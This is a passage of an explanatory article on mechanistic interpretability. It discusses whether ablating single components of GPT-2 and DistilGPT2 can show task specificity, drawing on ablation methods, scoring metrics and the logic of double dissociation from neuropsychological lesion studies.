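# Can ablating a single component show that it is specific to one task? The evidence from GPT-2

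## GPT-2, ablation and the meaning of task specificity

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Today's models are neural networks with many repeated parts, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part computes. In ablation, one of their standard experiments, they switch off one part while the model runs and measure how much worse the model does at some task. If the score drops, one natural conclusion is that the model uses the part for that task.

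That conclusion may be wrong, because some parts serve everything. Removing a house's main fuse stops the washing machine, but it also turns off the lights, so nobody thinks the fuse belongs to the washing machine. Someone who could see only the washing machine would have no way of knowing this. An experimenter who ablates part of a model and scores a single task is in much the same position. What must an ablation show before anyone can call the damage specific to the task? And which controls separate task-specific damage from general disruption, which also affects unrelated tasks?

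### GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. OpenAI trained them on about 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It did not then train them to follow instructions, so researchers test them by giving them text to continue.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
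| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 6 | 768 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | about 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Width is how many numbers the model holds for each token as it works. Many papers say the small model has 117 million parameters, a figure that OpenAI later attributed to an error. This figure and the corrected one refer to the same model, and *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) gives both.

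GPT-2 small is tiny and weak by current standards, but researchers keep using it partly because they already know so much about it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it handles indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They compared detailed work on one small model to the study of model organisms in biology. Other groups have since published circuits (sets of components that they claim carry out a task) for completing acronyms and for choosing a later year. Researchers can therefore compare a new method's results with a published circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used GPT-2 small for three such tasks, and *MechRL* (2026) trained a single program to search for circuits behind twelve of the model's behaviours.

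The other reason is that the experiments take little compute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a full set of single-head ablations with controls in about 200 seconds on an Apple M5 processor, without a graphics card. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, were able to test every head and every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, and all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential heads.

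Their results also limit how far anyone should generalise from GPT-2 small, since a finding about one of its heads may not hold in a model with the same architecture but different weights. He and colleagues ran the same tests on five such models, which shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in random seed. All six models got indirect object identification right at least 98.9% of the time. But carrying the answer took three heads in GPT-2 small and only two in each of the others, and at a stricter threshold the five also differed among themselves.

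DistilGPT2 is a common second model to test. Hugging Face made it by knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher". Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* model card names GPT-2 small as the teacher. The student began as a copy of every other layer of the teacher, but it kept some of the teacher's abilities much better than others. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that it chose the right name in 35.2% of indirect-object sentences, against 94.8% for GPT-2 small. When the task was to end "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, it kept 87.7% of its teacher's performance.

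### What there is to switch off

GPT-2 small turns each input token into a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each of the 12 layers then computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

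Every layer has two stages. In the first, 12 attention heads work in parallel, for a total of 144 in the model (DistilGPT2 has 72). A head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how strongly to "attend" to that token and each one before it, expressed as a set of weights. It then extracts a vector of 64 numbers from each of these positions and averages the vectors using those weights. The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network of 3,072 neurons that processes each position separately.

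Between the heads and the residual stream lies a step that matters a good deal for ablation. The layer sets the 12 results of 64 numbers end to end, which gives 768 numbers, and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into 12 blocks and adding up the products:

output = W₀r₀ + W₁r₁ + … + W₁₁r₁₁

Here r₇, for example, is the result of head 7, and W₇ is its block of the matrix. Each head therefore makes a separate contribution, and a researcher can remove one and leave the other eleven in that layer unchanged. Setting numbers 448 to 511 to zero before the projection removes head 7 alone, because those numbers hold its entire result. After the projection, each of the 768 numbers is a mixture of all twelve heads, so setting the same numbers to zero removes part of every head's contribution. Huang found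 this mistake in existing ablation code. It is easy to make because the attention block's finished output is the natural place to intervene in the software.

Additivity also explains how damage from an ablation spreads. Every later layer takes the running total as its input, so removing one term changes the input to all of them, including layers that did not need the missing information.

Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero. L10H7, which Wang and colleagues write as 10.7, is the eighth head of the eleventh layer. Corresponding heads in different models can have different names. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's comparison, L4H1 was the DistilGPT2 head whose attention on the year task best matched that of GPT-2's L9H1.

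### Ablation and its measures

Here, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can switch off separately: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in the model's activity that a researcher has isolated). Ablating a component means removing its contribution during a run and recording what changes. The usual forms of ablation differ in what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another input. The choice of replacement can change the result, sometimes drastically.

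Three measures of the damage recur. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top choice is correct. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, measured in nats. A fall of 0.69 nats halves the probability, and a fall of 1 nat divides it by about 2.7. Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes, it equals the log-odds between the two, so the probabilities of all other words don't affect it.

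The sentence about Mary and John illustrates the differences. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The first row below treats those averages as if they came from a single sentence. The two ablations are invented.

| | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | Log-probability of "Mary" | Logit difference |
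|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.49 | 0.014 | −0.71 | 3.56 |
| Ablation A | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| Ablation B | 0.245 | 0.007 | −1.41 | 3.56 |

Neither ablation changes accuracy, provided no other word overtakes "Mary". By log-probability, ablation B is more harmful, with a loss of 0.69 nats against 0.49 for A. By logit difference, only A is harmful, because it weakens the model's preference for "Mary" over the other name, while B halves the probability of both names. A component whose ablation has B's effect might help the model predict that some name comes next.

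Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit difference for this reason, though they advise computing several measures. They also note that damage can change the logit difference merely by flattening the model's probabilities, which looks like an improvement when the model initially favours the wrong answer. By the same arithmetic, flattening looks like the loss of a skill when the model initially favours the right answer. Logit difference is a more focused measure than log-probability, but general disruption can lower either.

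### Four claims

When ablating a component lowers the score on a task, researchers can make at least four claims about that component, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that the component is necessary, in the sense that it affects the task. An ablation effect is direct evidence for this, at least on the kind of prompt the experimenter used. "Necessary" is a strong word for it, because a loss of half a nat means only that the model does the task less well. A necessary component also need not be sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda separate experiments that break a behaviour from experiments that restore it, and show with small made-up circuits that the two can identify different components. Finding no effect is only weak evidence that a component plays no part in the task, since later parts of the model sometimes make up for the missing one.

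A component is specific to a task if it affects that task more than others. One of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", illustrates how a component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Head L0H0 copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by making "Prize" a more likely completion. Disrupting either one makes the completion fail, so both are necessary. But a head that copies the previous word forward would presumably be just as useful for "Los Angeles" or "prime minister", while the neuron responds to only one phrase. Measurements on "Nobel Peace" alone cannot reveal this difference, however precise they are. To find it, one has to disrupt each component on a second task as well and compare the two effects.

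A component may also carry information particular to the task. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model must represent that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that ablating a component will do damage if it matters for any of these. To find out which, they recommend replacing the component's output with its output on a carefully chosen second prompt. Using "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using the same sentence in Italian changes only the language. This is resample ablation with a controlled difference between the two inputs. It can show what the component contributes, whereas replacing the output with zeros would show only that something is missing.

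The most ambitious claim is that the component performs a known step of the computation. Wang and colleagues made this claim about three heads, called name movers, which they say copy the remaining name to the output. Ablation could not have established this, so they examined directly how the heads work. On average, the heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name and computed what each head would add to the output, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

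Huang sets out a similar ladder of claims, in which an intervention effect ranks below a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role ranks highest. Higher claims generally take more work to establish, but a component can have a known mechanistic role without being specific to one task. Induction heads are the best example. When a token A has appeared earlier in the text with B after it, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to produce it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stated this rule exactly in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and argued that such heads may account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text. Wang and colleagues also found induction heads in the circuit for indirect objects, where the heads' output helps to mark the position of the repeated name. A researcher who ablated one of these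 heads and tested only sentences about Mary and John could find a real, repeatable loss and describe the head's mechanism correctly, but would still be wrong to call it an indirect-object head.

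## What the logic of lesion studies requires

Neuropsychologists infer what a part of the brain does from patients who have lost it, and they too have to distinguish specific damage from general disruption. They have argued about what such a loss proves since at least the 1950s, and most of the argument also applies to language models.

### The specificity contrast

Write S(T) for the intact model's score on task T, and S₍c₎(T) for its score with component c ablated. The ablation effect is the difference:

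E(c, T) = S(T) − S₍c₎(T)

The specificity contrast between a target task A and an off-target task B is the difference between two such effects:

D(c; A, B) = E(c, A) − E(c, B)

If ablating a head worsens performance by 0.50 nats on task A and 0.30 nats on task B, the contrast is 0.20 nats. Subtracting the effect on B is meant to remove general disruption, but it does so only if general disruption harms both tasks equally, and often it doesn't.

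A simpler problem is sampling error. Researchers estimate each effect from a limited set of prompts. They often test the two effects separately, find that only the one on A is statistically significant, and conclude that the component is specific to A. Suppose both effects in the example have a standard error of 0.20 nats. The effect on A is then 2.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.01) and the effect on B is 1.5 (p ≈ 0.13). If the two sets of prompts are independent, the contrast has a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28 nats. The contrast itself is 0.20 nats, which is only 0.7 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.48), so the experiment gives almost no reason to think that the ablation harmed performance on A more than on B.

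In 2011, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers looked for this mistake in neuroscience papers from top journals. Scientifically Sound's *Confused interactions* (2019), which discusses their audit, reports that researchers were still making it. The remedy is to test the contrast directly. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) describes a rule of this kind that Crawford and colleagues proposed for single patients. The difference between a patient's two scores must be significant when compared with the differences between the same two scores in a control group.

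### Comparison with other components

A reliably positive contrast can still be weak evidence that the component is specific to task A. If task A is more fragile than the other task, ablating almost any component will hurt task A more. The experimenter therefore needs to compute the contrast for other components too, to see how large it usually is. GPT-2 small has 143 other heads to compare with.

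How unusual a contrast is also depends on how strongly the two effects are normally correlated. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with 157 patients from a hospital in Rome, most of whom had damage to the left side of the brain. Their scores for naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84. If the scores had been unrelated, about 79 patients would have scored above average on one test and below average on the other, but only 20 did. Nine or ten would have scored at least one standard deviation above average on one test and at least one below on the other, but none did. The scores are correlated partly because a severe injury tends to lower all of them. Similarly, ablating an important component of a language model plausibly has large effects on many tasks.

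A standardised contrast takes this into account. Let z_A be the number of standard deviations by which a component's effect on A exceeds the average component's effect on A, let z_B be the same for B, and let r be the correlation between the two effects across components. Then

u(c) = (z_A − z_B) / √(2 − 2r)

The denominator is the standard deviation of z_A − z_B. When z_A and z_B are uncorrelated, a gap of 1 between them gives u = 0.71, which is not unusual, but when their correlation is 0.84, the same gap gives u = 1.77.

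Bates and colleagues also warn against using healthy people as the reference group, because they make so few errors that their scores hardly vary and can't show how performance on two tests diverges after brain damage. They recommend a large group of unselected patients instead. For a language model, the equivalent is a large set of other ablations, not the intact model's variation from prompt to prompt. If most of those ablations do almost nothing, the effects won't follow a bell curve, and reporting the component's rank is safer than reporting a probability computed from u.

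Even a top rank is weak evidence if the researcher picked the component because of it, since one of the 144 heads must have the largest contrast. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with a single mechanism and still found lesions that seemed to separate two tasks. They argue that these cases were the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. If a component was chosen for its extreme contrast, that contrast has to appear again on held-out data.

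### How the scale can decide the answer

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 98% to 90% on task A and from 60% to 45% on task B. Which task did the ablation harm more?

| Measure of the loss | Task A | Task B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8 | 15 | B |
| Share of correct answers lost | 8.2% | 25% | B |
| Factor by which errors rose | 5 | 1.4 | A |
| Log-odds | 1.69 | 0.61 | A |

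The log-odds of a correct answer are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. They fall from 3.89 to 2.20 on task A and from 0.41 to −0.20 on task B. Near 100% accuracy, a change of a few percentage points changes the log-odds a lot. All four rows correctly describe the same four accuracies, but the specificity contrast is negative in two rows and positive in the other two.

Psychologists know this as the problem of removable interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one variable (here, the ablation) depends on another (here, the task). Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a correct response is interesting only as a reflection of some underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. Many interactions have no clear meaning until a researcher specifies how that quantity translates into the probability. An ablation might reduce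 some underlying ability by the same amount in both tasks and still produce the figures above, because the same reduction can change accuracy by a different amount at 98% than at 60%.

Psychologists have had to repeat this lesson often, which suggests that the field has not fully absorbed it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, surveyed the field 33 years after Loftus and gave examples from research on forgetting and ageing where applying the lesson prevents wrong conclusions. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, note that the problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes and with scales that have a floor or a ceiling. Accuracy on a set of prompts has both features. Measuring log-probability in nats instead does not remove the problem, because log-probability is also only one of the possible scales.

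Some results hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order and applies to both tasks. If A falls from 90% to 40% while B falls from 80% to 60%, A has lost more on any such scale, because the drop from 90 to 40 includes the whole drop from 80 to 60. On a graph, the lines for the two tasks cross. In the table's example, the lines don't cross and the ranges (98 to 90, and 60 to 45) don't overlap, so either task can show the larger drop, depending on which part of the scale is stretched.

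Researchers should, where possible, choose tasks, or prompts within them, on which the intact model scores about the same. The task with the lower score after ablation has then lost more on any scale applied to both tasks. Where this is impossible, as it may be for copying and arithmetic in GPT-2 small because they differ so much in difficulty, researchers can at least compute the difference between the losses on two scales and check whether its sign changes. Equal starting scores do not resolve Loftus's deeper worry, since 80% on one task may reflect more spare ability than 80% on another.

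### Why a harder task can fail first

In a single dissociation, a lesion harms one task and spares another. This can happen because the damaged part is specific to the harmed task, or just because that task is harder. Davies quotes an example from Karl Lashley's work on brain lesions in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but destroying up to 50% left the habit of running a simpler maze intact. A 30% lesion would therefore have produced a single dissociation between the mazes wherever the experimenter made it. Tim Shallice, a neuropsychologist, gave a simpler example: a patient who can read common words but not rare ones probably doesn't have a separate system for rare words.

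Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a solution in 1955, when he was asking whether damage to the temporal lobes affected vision specifically. He pointed out that an intact sense of touch wasn't enough to show this, because visual discrimination might simply be more vulnerable to damage. Better evidence would include a second lesion, somewhere else, that harmed touch and spared vision. He called this pair of results a double dissociation. The second lesion would be hard to explain if vision were just the more fragile ability.

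It is possible to explain, though. Bates and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in how much they have lost of a single resource, such as attention or working memory. The table below uses their two levels of remaining capacity, with invented scores. Performance on task A falls in proportion to capacity, while performance on task B changes little at first and then drops sharply.

| Remaining capacity | Score on task A | Score on task B |
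|---|---|---|
| 100% (intact) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% (lesion 1) | 75% | 97% |
| 30% (lesion 2) | 30% | 10% |

If lesion 1 harms task A more than task B and lesion 2 does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation by the usual definition, even if the lesions differ only in severity. Shallice called double dissociations produced by severity alone resource artefacts.

He also showed how to exclude them, by comparing two lesions on each task instead of two tasks after one lesion. Lesion 1 must leave the lower score on task A, and lesion 2 must leave the lower score on task B. The lesions in the table fail this test because lesion 2 leaves the lower score on both tasks.

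The proof starts by assuming that both scores depend on a single resource and that losing more of it never improves either score. If lesion 1 leaves a lower score on A than lesion 2 does, lesion 1 must have destroyed more of the resource. If lesion 2 leaves the lower score on B, lesion 2 must have destroyed more. Both cannot be true, so a single resource cannot explain the pattern. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, apply the same reasoning to conscious perception, where one measure of awareness can rise while another falls. The argument relies only on the order of scores within each task, which a change of scale cannot alter. This makes the stricter form of double dissociation much more useful than a single contrast, and a table that scores several tasks after ablating each task's components is a natural place to look for it.

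### The dispute over double dissociation

Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" of specificity. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that specificity does not follow logically from a double dissociation, and few people now claim that it does. Davies doubts that neuropsychologists ever relied on that claim. In his account, a double dissociation supports separate mental components as evidence supports any scientific theory, because it is easier to explain if the theory is true.

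Each rival explanation of a double dissociation could apply to a network. Two parts may both serve both tasks, with task A depending more on one and task B on the other. Or there may be no distinct parts. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, while the other has the reverse problem. This does not show that the brain has a separate module for vision at 9 degrees. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, credits Dunn and Kirsner with showing in 1988 that double dissociation does not, in general, justify inferring separate modules.

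*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives an example from an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. The network, which had learned 40 words, was meant to help explain two patients. One read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Removing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on an exact meaning, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Yet both sets of connections took part in reading both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters.

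Plaut also found that lesions of equal size had very different effects, depending on which connections they removed. Random damage at either site could sometimes produce either deficit, so an experimenter who made only one lesion at each site might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is largely about what counts as a module, since the two sites contributed to different degrees to two kinds of word. He and Nick Chater had earlier found that double dissociations tended to vanish from networks without specialised parts once the networks were large enough. Some early studies used networks so small that single units had large effects and behaved like modules. The same could happen in other models with few components. Bullinaria later found an exception to the pattern in large networks. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 items that followed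 a rule and 20 that didn't, showing it the irregular items more often because they were harder to learn. When they appeared about 30 times as often, he could produce a full crossover by choosing the right amounts of two types of damage. He had to balance frequency and regularity carefully, but they also offset each other in real language, where irregular words tend to survive only if they are common.

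The simulation closest to ablating a single head is by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*. They trained small networks to judge logic problems and then forced one hidden unit at a time to zero. In one network, removing unit H6 caused 192 errors on "not both" problems and none on any other type. Removing H5 caused 192 errors on "if … then" problems and none on the rest. This is a very clean double dissociation. But when they examined what made the intact units respond, they found that H5 was also tuned to "not both" problems, even though removing it had caused no errors on them.

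Much of this dispute can be set aside if the question is only whether a component is specific to a task, because a component can matter more for task A than for task B without being a module. The main possibility that a single dissociation leaves open is that A is merely the more fragile task. A strict double dissociation is good evidence against that, but it cannot show that the component plays no part in B.

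### The Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried lesion studies on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They worked with a faithful simulation of the chip that can run the original games. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

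| Games that the lesion stopped | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

How many transistors appear specific to one game depends on which other games are tested. On average, about 1,755 lesions stopped a given game. A researcher who tested only that game could correctly have called all of those transistors necessary for it, although 1,560 of them were necessary for all three games. Testing one other game as a control would have left about 129 candidates for specificity on average, and testing both would have left 62.

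Those 62 transistors look specific to a particular game, but Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading. The chip's design is known. Its transistors carry out simple functions such as adding two binary digits, and no part of it is specific to Donkey Kong. If one game's code uses an operation before the first frame and the code of the other two games does not, the transistors that carry out that operation will seem specific to that game. But a fourth game might also use them, and so might Space Invaders a few seconds later, since the test ended at the first frame.

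The same reasoning applies to any list of off-target tasks. Write O for the list, and compare the effect on A with the largest effect on any task in it:

D(c; A, O) = E(c, A) − max E(c, B), for B in O

Adding a task to O can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a longer list can only reduce the contrast or leave it unchanged. A claim of specificity is therefore relative to the tasks tested. "Specific to copying" means "more important for copying than for these other tasks", and the claim should list those tasks.

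The choice of control tasks matters more than their number. A control task that has little in common with the target task will reveal only crude damage. A much more demanding test uses a control task that needs everything the target needs except the step the component supposedly performs. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that lesions to the processor would be easier to interpret if the chip ran code that repeated a single operation.

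Interpretability researchers have started to ask for this kind of precision. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. What an experimenter can learn about a component is similarly limited by the variations tried. They argue that an ablation supports a claim about the chosen intervention and prompts but does not show that the behaviour has a unique location. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten papers for a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims and found that none had one. Because they chose the papers by hand, the result does not show how common the omission is. A list of untested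 tasks would belong in such a section.

### Graded lesions and controls matched for damage

A lesion can also be too destructive to reveal anything about specificity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most across languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, perplexity on held-out text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between.) Across the six models studied, such lesions also made internal activity 60% worse at predicting brain scans of people listening to a story. The researchers take this as a sign that the lost computations resemble something in the brain. But a model this damaged has lost nearly all its abilities, so most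 measurements of it would probably get worse.

Their lesions of parameters important for a single language are more informative. These lesions left the model's general abilities largely intact and mainly weakened its predictions for native speakers of the matching language. Cui and colleagues also compared their main lesion with a random ablation. A random control can show that the selected parameters matter more than arbitrary ones, but if it matches only the number of parameters, the two lesioned models may differ so much in how well they still work that any task would show a difference between them.

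A better control matches the harm. Let K be some measure of overall competence, such as loss on ordinary text or the average score on a broad set of unrelated tasks. The experimenter ablates component c and records how far K falls. Next comes damage g to other parts of the model, chosen without regard to task A and increased until K has fallen by the same amount. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects on A:

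M(c) = E(c, A) − E(g, A), with E(g, K) = E(c, K)

Suppose that ablating c lowers accuracy on A from 90% to 60% and slightly reduces overall competence. If general damage that causes the same overall loss lowers accuracy on A only to 85%, the component matters for A in a way that general disruption doesn't explain. If general damage lowers it to 62%, the task is fragile and the component may have no special importance for it. The comparison accounts for differences in difficulty because both kinds of damage lower accuracy on a fragile task. Both models are also scored on the same task from the same starting point, so no change of scale can reverse the sign of M.

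Graded lesions extend this comparison from a single point to a curve. An experimenter can multiply a head's output by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, plot the score on A against the score on K, and draw the same curve for general damage. If A falls much more for the same loss on K when the head is the target, this is evidence of specificity that does not depend on one arbitrary level of damage. Partial lesions can also avoid a floor effect, where every task has failed and the contrast is lost, while heavier lesions can reveal harm hidden by a ceiling effect.

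The phrase "general damage" is imprecise because there is more than one kind. Bullinaria found that removing hidden units and removing connections impaired his two types of item at different relative rates, so a component could appear task-specific against one control but not the other. It therefore makes sense to try several controls, including ablating random heads, adding noise and weakening all the weights uniformly. Each random control also needs many draws, because Plaut's lesions of equal size differed so much in their effects.

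## How the choice of ablation produces general damage

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else, even if only zeros, and the replacement can itself impair performance on every task. Ablating a component with a narrow function, or none of interest, may therefore disrupt the whole model because the experimenter chose a bad replacement.

### What each method removes

Write a(x) for a component's output on input x, and split it into two parts:

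a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on input x and that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation can give different results. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

Suppose a component outputs a single number, 11 when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Its average over a balanced set of sentences is 10. On a "Mary" sentence, the four methods do the following:

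| Ablation | New output | Change | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 | Neither the constant nor the information |
| Mean | 10 | −1 | The constant, without the information |
| Resample | 11 or 9 | 0 or −2 | The constant, with information from another sentence |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | Depends on the model | A constant, without the information |

Ten of the eleven units that zero ablation removes have nothing to do with the names, but they may still matter a great deal. During training, the later layers adapted to a component that always added about 10, so that 10 can work as a bias, a fixed amount added whatever the input. For example, a later neuron that responds only when its input exceeds 8 would respond to every sentence in the intact model and to none after zeroing. If many tasks use that neuron, zeroing the component impairs all of them.

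This problem seems to be worse in GPT-2 than in many newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes ablating the 1% of units most involved in various points of grammar, once by replacing their activations with zeros and once with their averages. The performance drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or more in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models where the methods agreed, the average activations were almost zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same operation. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered arithmetic scores by about 60% with zeros and 55% with averages, but this similarity is weak evidence that the choice matters little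 in GPT-2.

### A reference set of sentences with three names

Mean ablation also requires choosing which texts to average over. Wang and colleagues used it in their study of indirect objects because they had found zero ablation noisy and suspected that later components relied on the average output as a bias. In every sentence of their task, one name occurs twice, so a head that signals the repetition gives much the same signal each time, and averaging its output over those sentences preserves the signal.

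They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", where no name repeats and there is no single correct answer. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammar the same. The table compares this choice with the alternatives.

| Information in a head's output | Zero | Mean over varied web text | Mean over the task's sentences | Mean over three-name sentences |
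|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output on all text | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A name should come next | Removed | Mostly removed | Kept | Kept |
| One name has occurred twice | Removed | Mostly removed | Kept | Removed |
| Which name is correct | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

If a head only makes names in general more likely, zeroing it could considerably lower the log-probability of "Mary". Replacing its output with the three-name average would do almost nothing, because the average also makes names more likely. The choice of reference set therefore excludes this kind of contribution from what the experiment measures, and part of any specificity it finds comes from that choice. This design is reasonable for studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but it provides poor evidence that the heads matter little elsewhere, because the ablation leaves in place most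 of what another task might need.

Three-name averages are tied to particular positions in particular templates, so they have no counterpart in an arithmetic prompt. The researcher must choose a second reference set for arithmetic, and the comparison between tasks then depends on both choices, because one set might remove much more information than the other. Researchers can check for this by repeating both measurements with a single replacement value, such as the component's average over varied text.

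*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. It tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a newer model with about 32 billion parameters. Replacing the values of the neurons most important for language tasks with counterfactual values lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on those tasks and 0.4 points on others, a ratio of 49. Replacing them with averages over a body of text lowered accuracy by 6.2 and 0.6 points, a ratio of 10.3. Both results point to specificity, but the first ratio is almost five times the second for the same neurons.

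### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component. They distinguish two ways in which replacing the component's output does harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used, and only this harm reflects what the component contributes. Spoofing adds misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never arose in training.

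To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = arg min over a of E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M_a(x) is the prediction when the component always outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two are. E averages over the inputs of one task. Li and Janson usually start with a at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains the model.

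No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*, the constant that does the least damage on average. Zero and the mean are both constants, so each does at least as much damage as a*. Resampling uses a different value each time, but each of those values would do at least as much damage on average as a* if used for every input, so resampling does too.

Li and Janson applied six ablation methods to the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The table shows four of them. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with random names.

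| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation could have been avoided without giving the model back any information about the input. The avoidable share was larger for resampling than for mean ablation, presumably because resampling often inserts the wrong name, while mean ablation doesn't insert a name at all.

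Optimal ablation also has weaknesses as a test of specificity. The constant is chosen to be the best one for a given task, so it can contain any information that stays the same throughout that task, including that a name comes next. The constant will also differ between the target and off-target tasks. Li and Janson acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value, and that the chosen constant may bring in mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. The measured damage is best understood as a lower limit on the damage from losing the component's information about the input.

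### Twelve neurons that passed the random control

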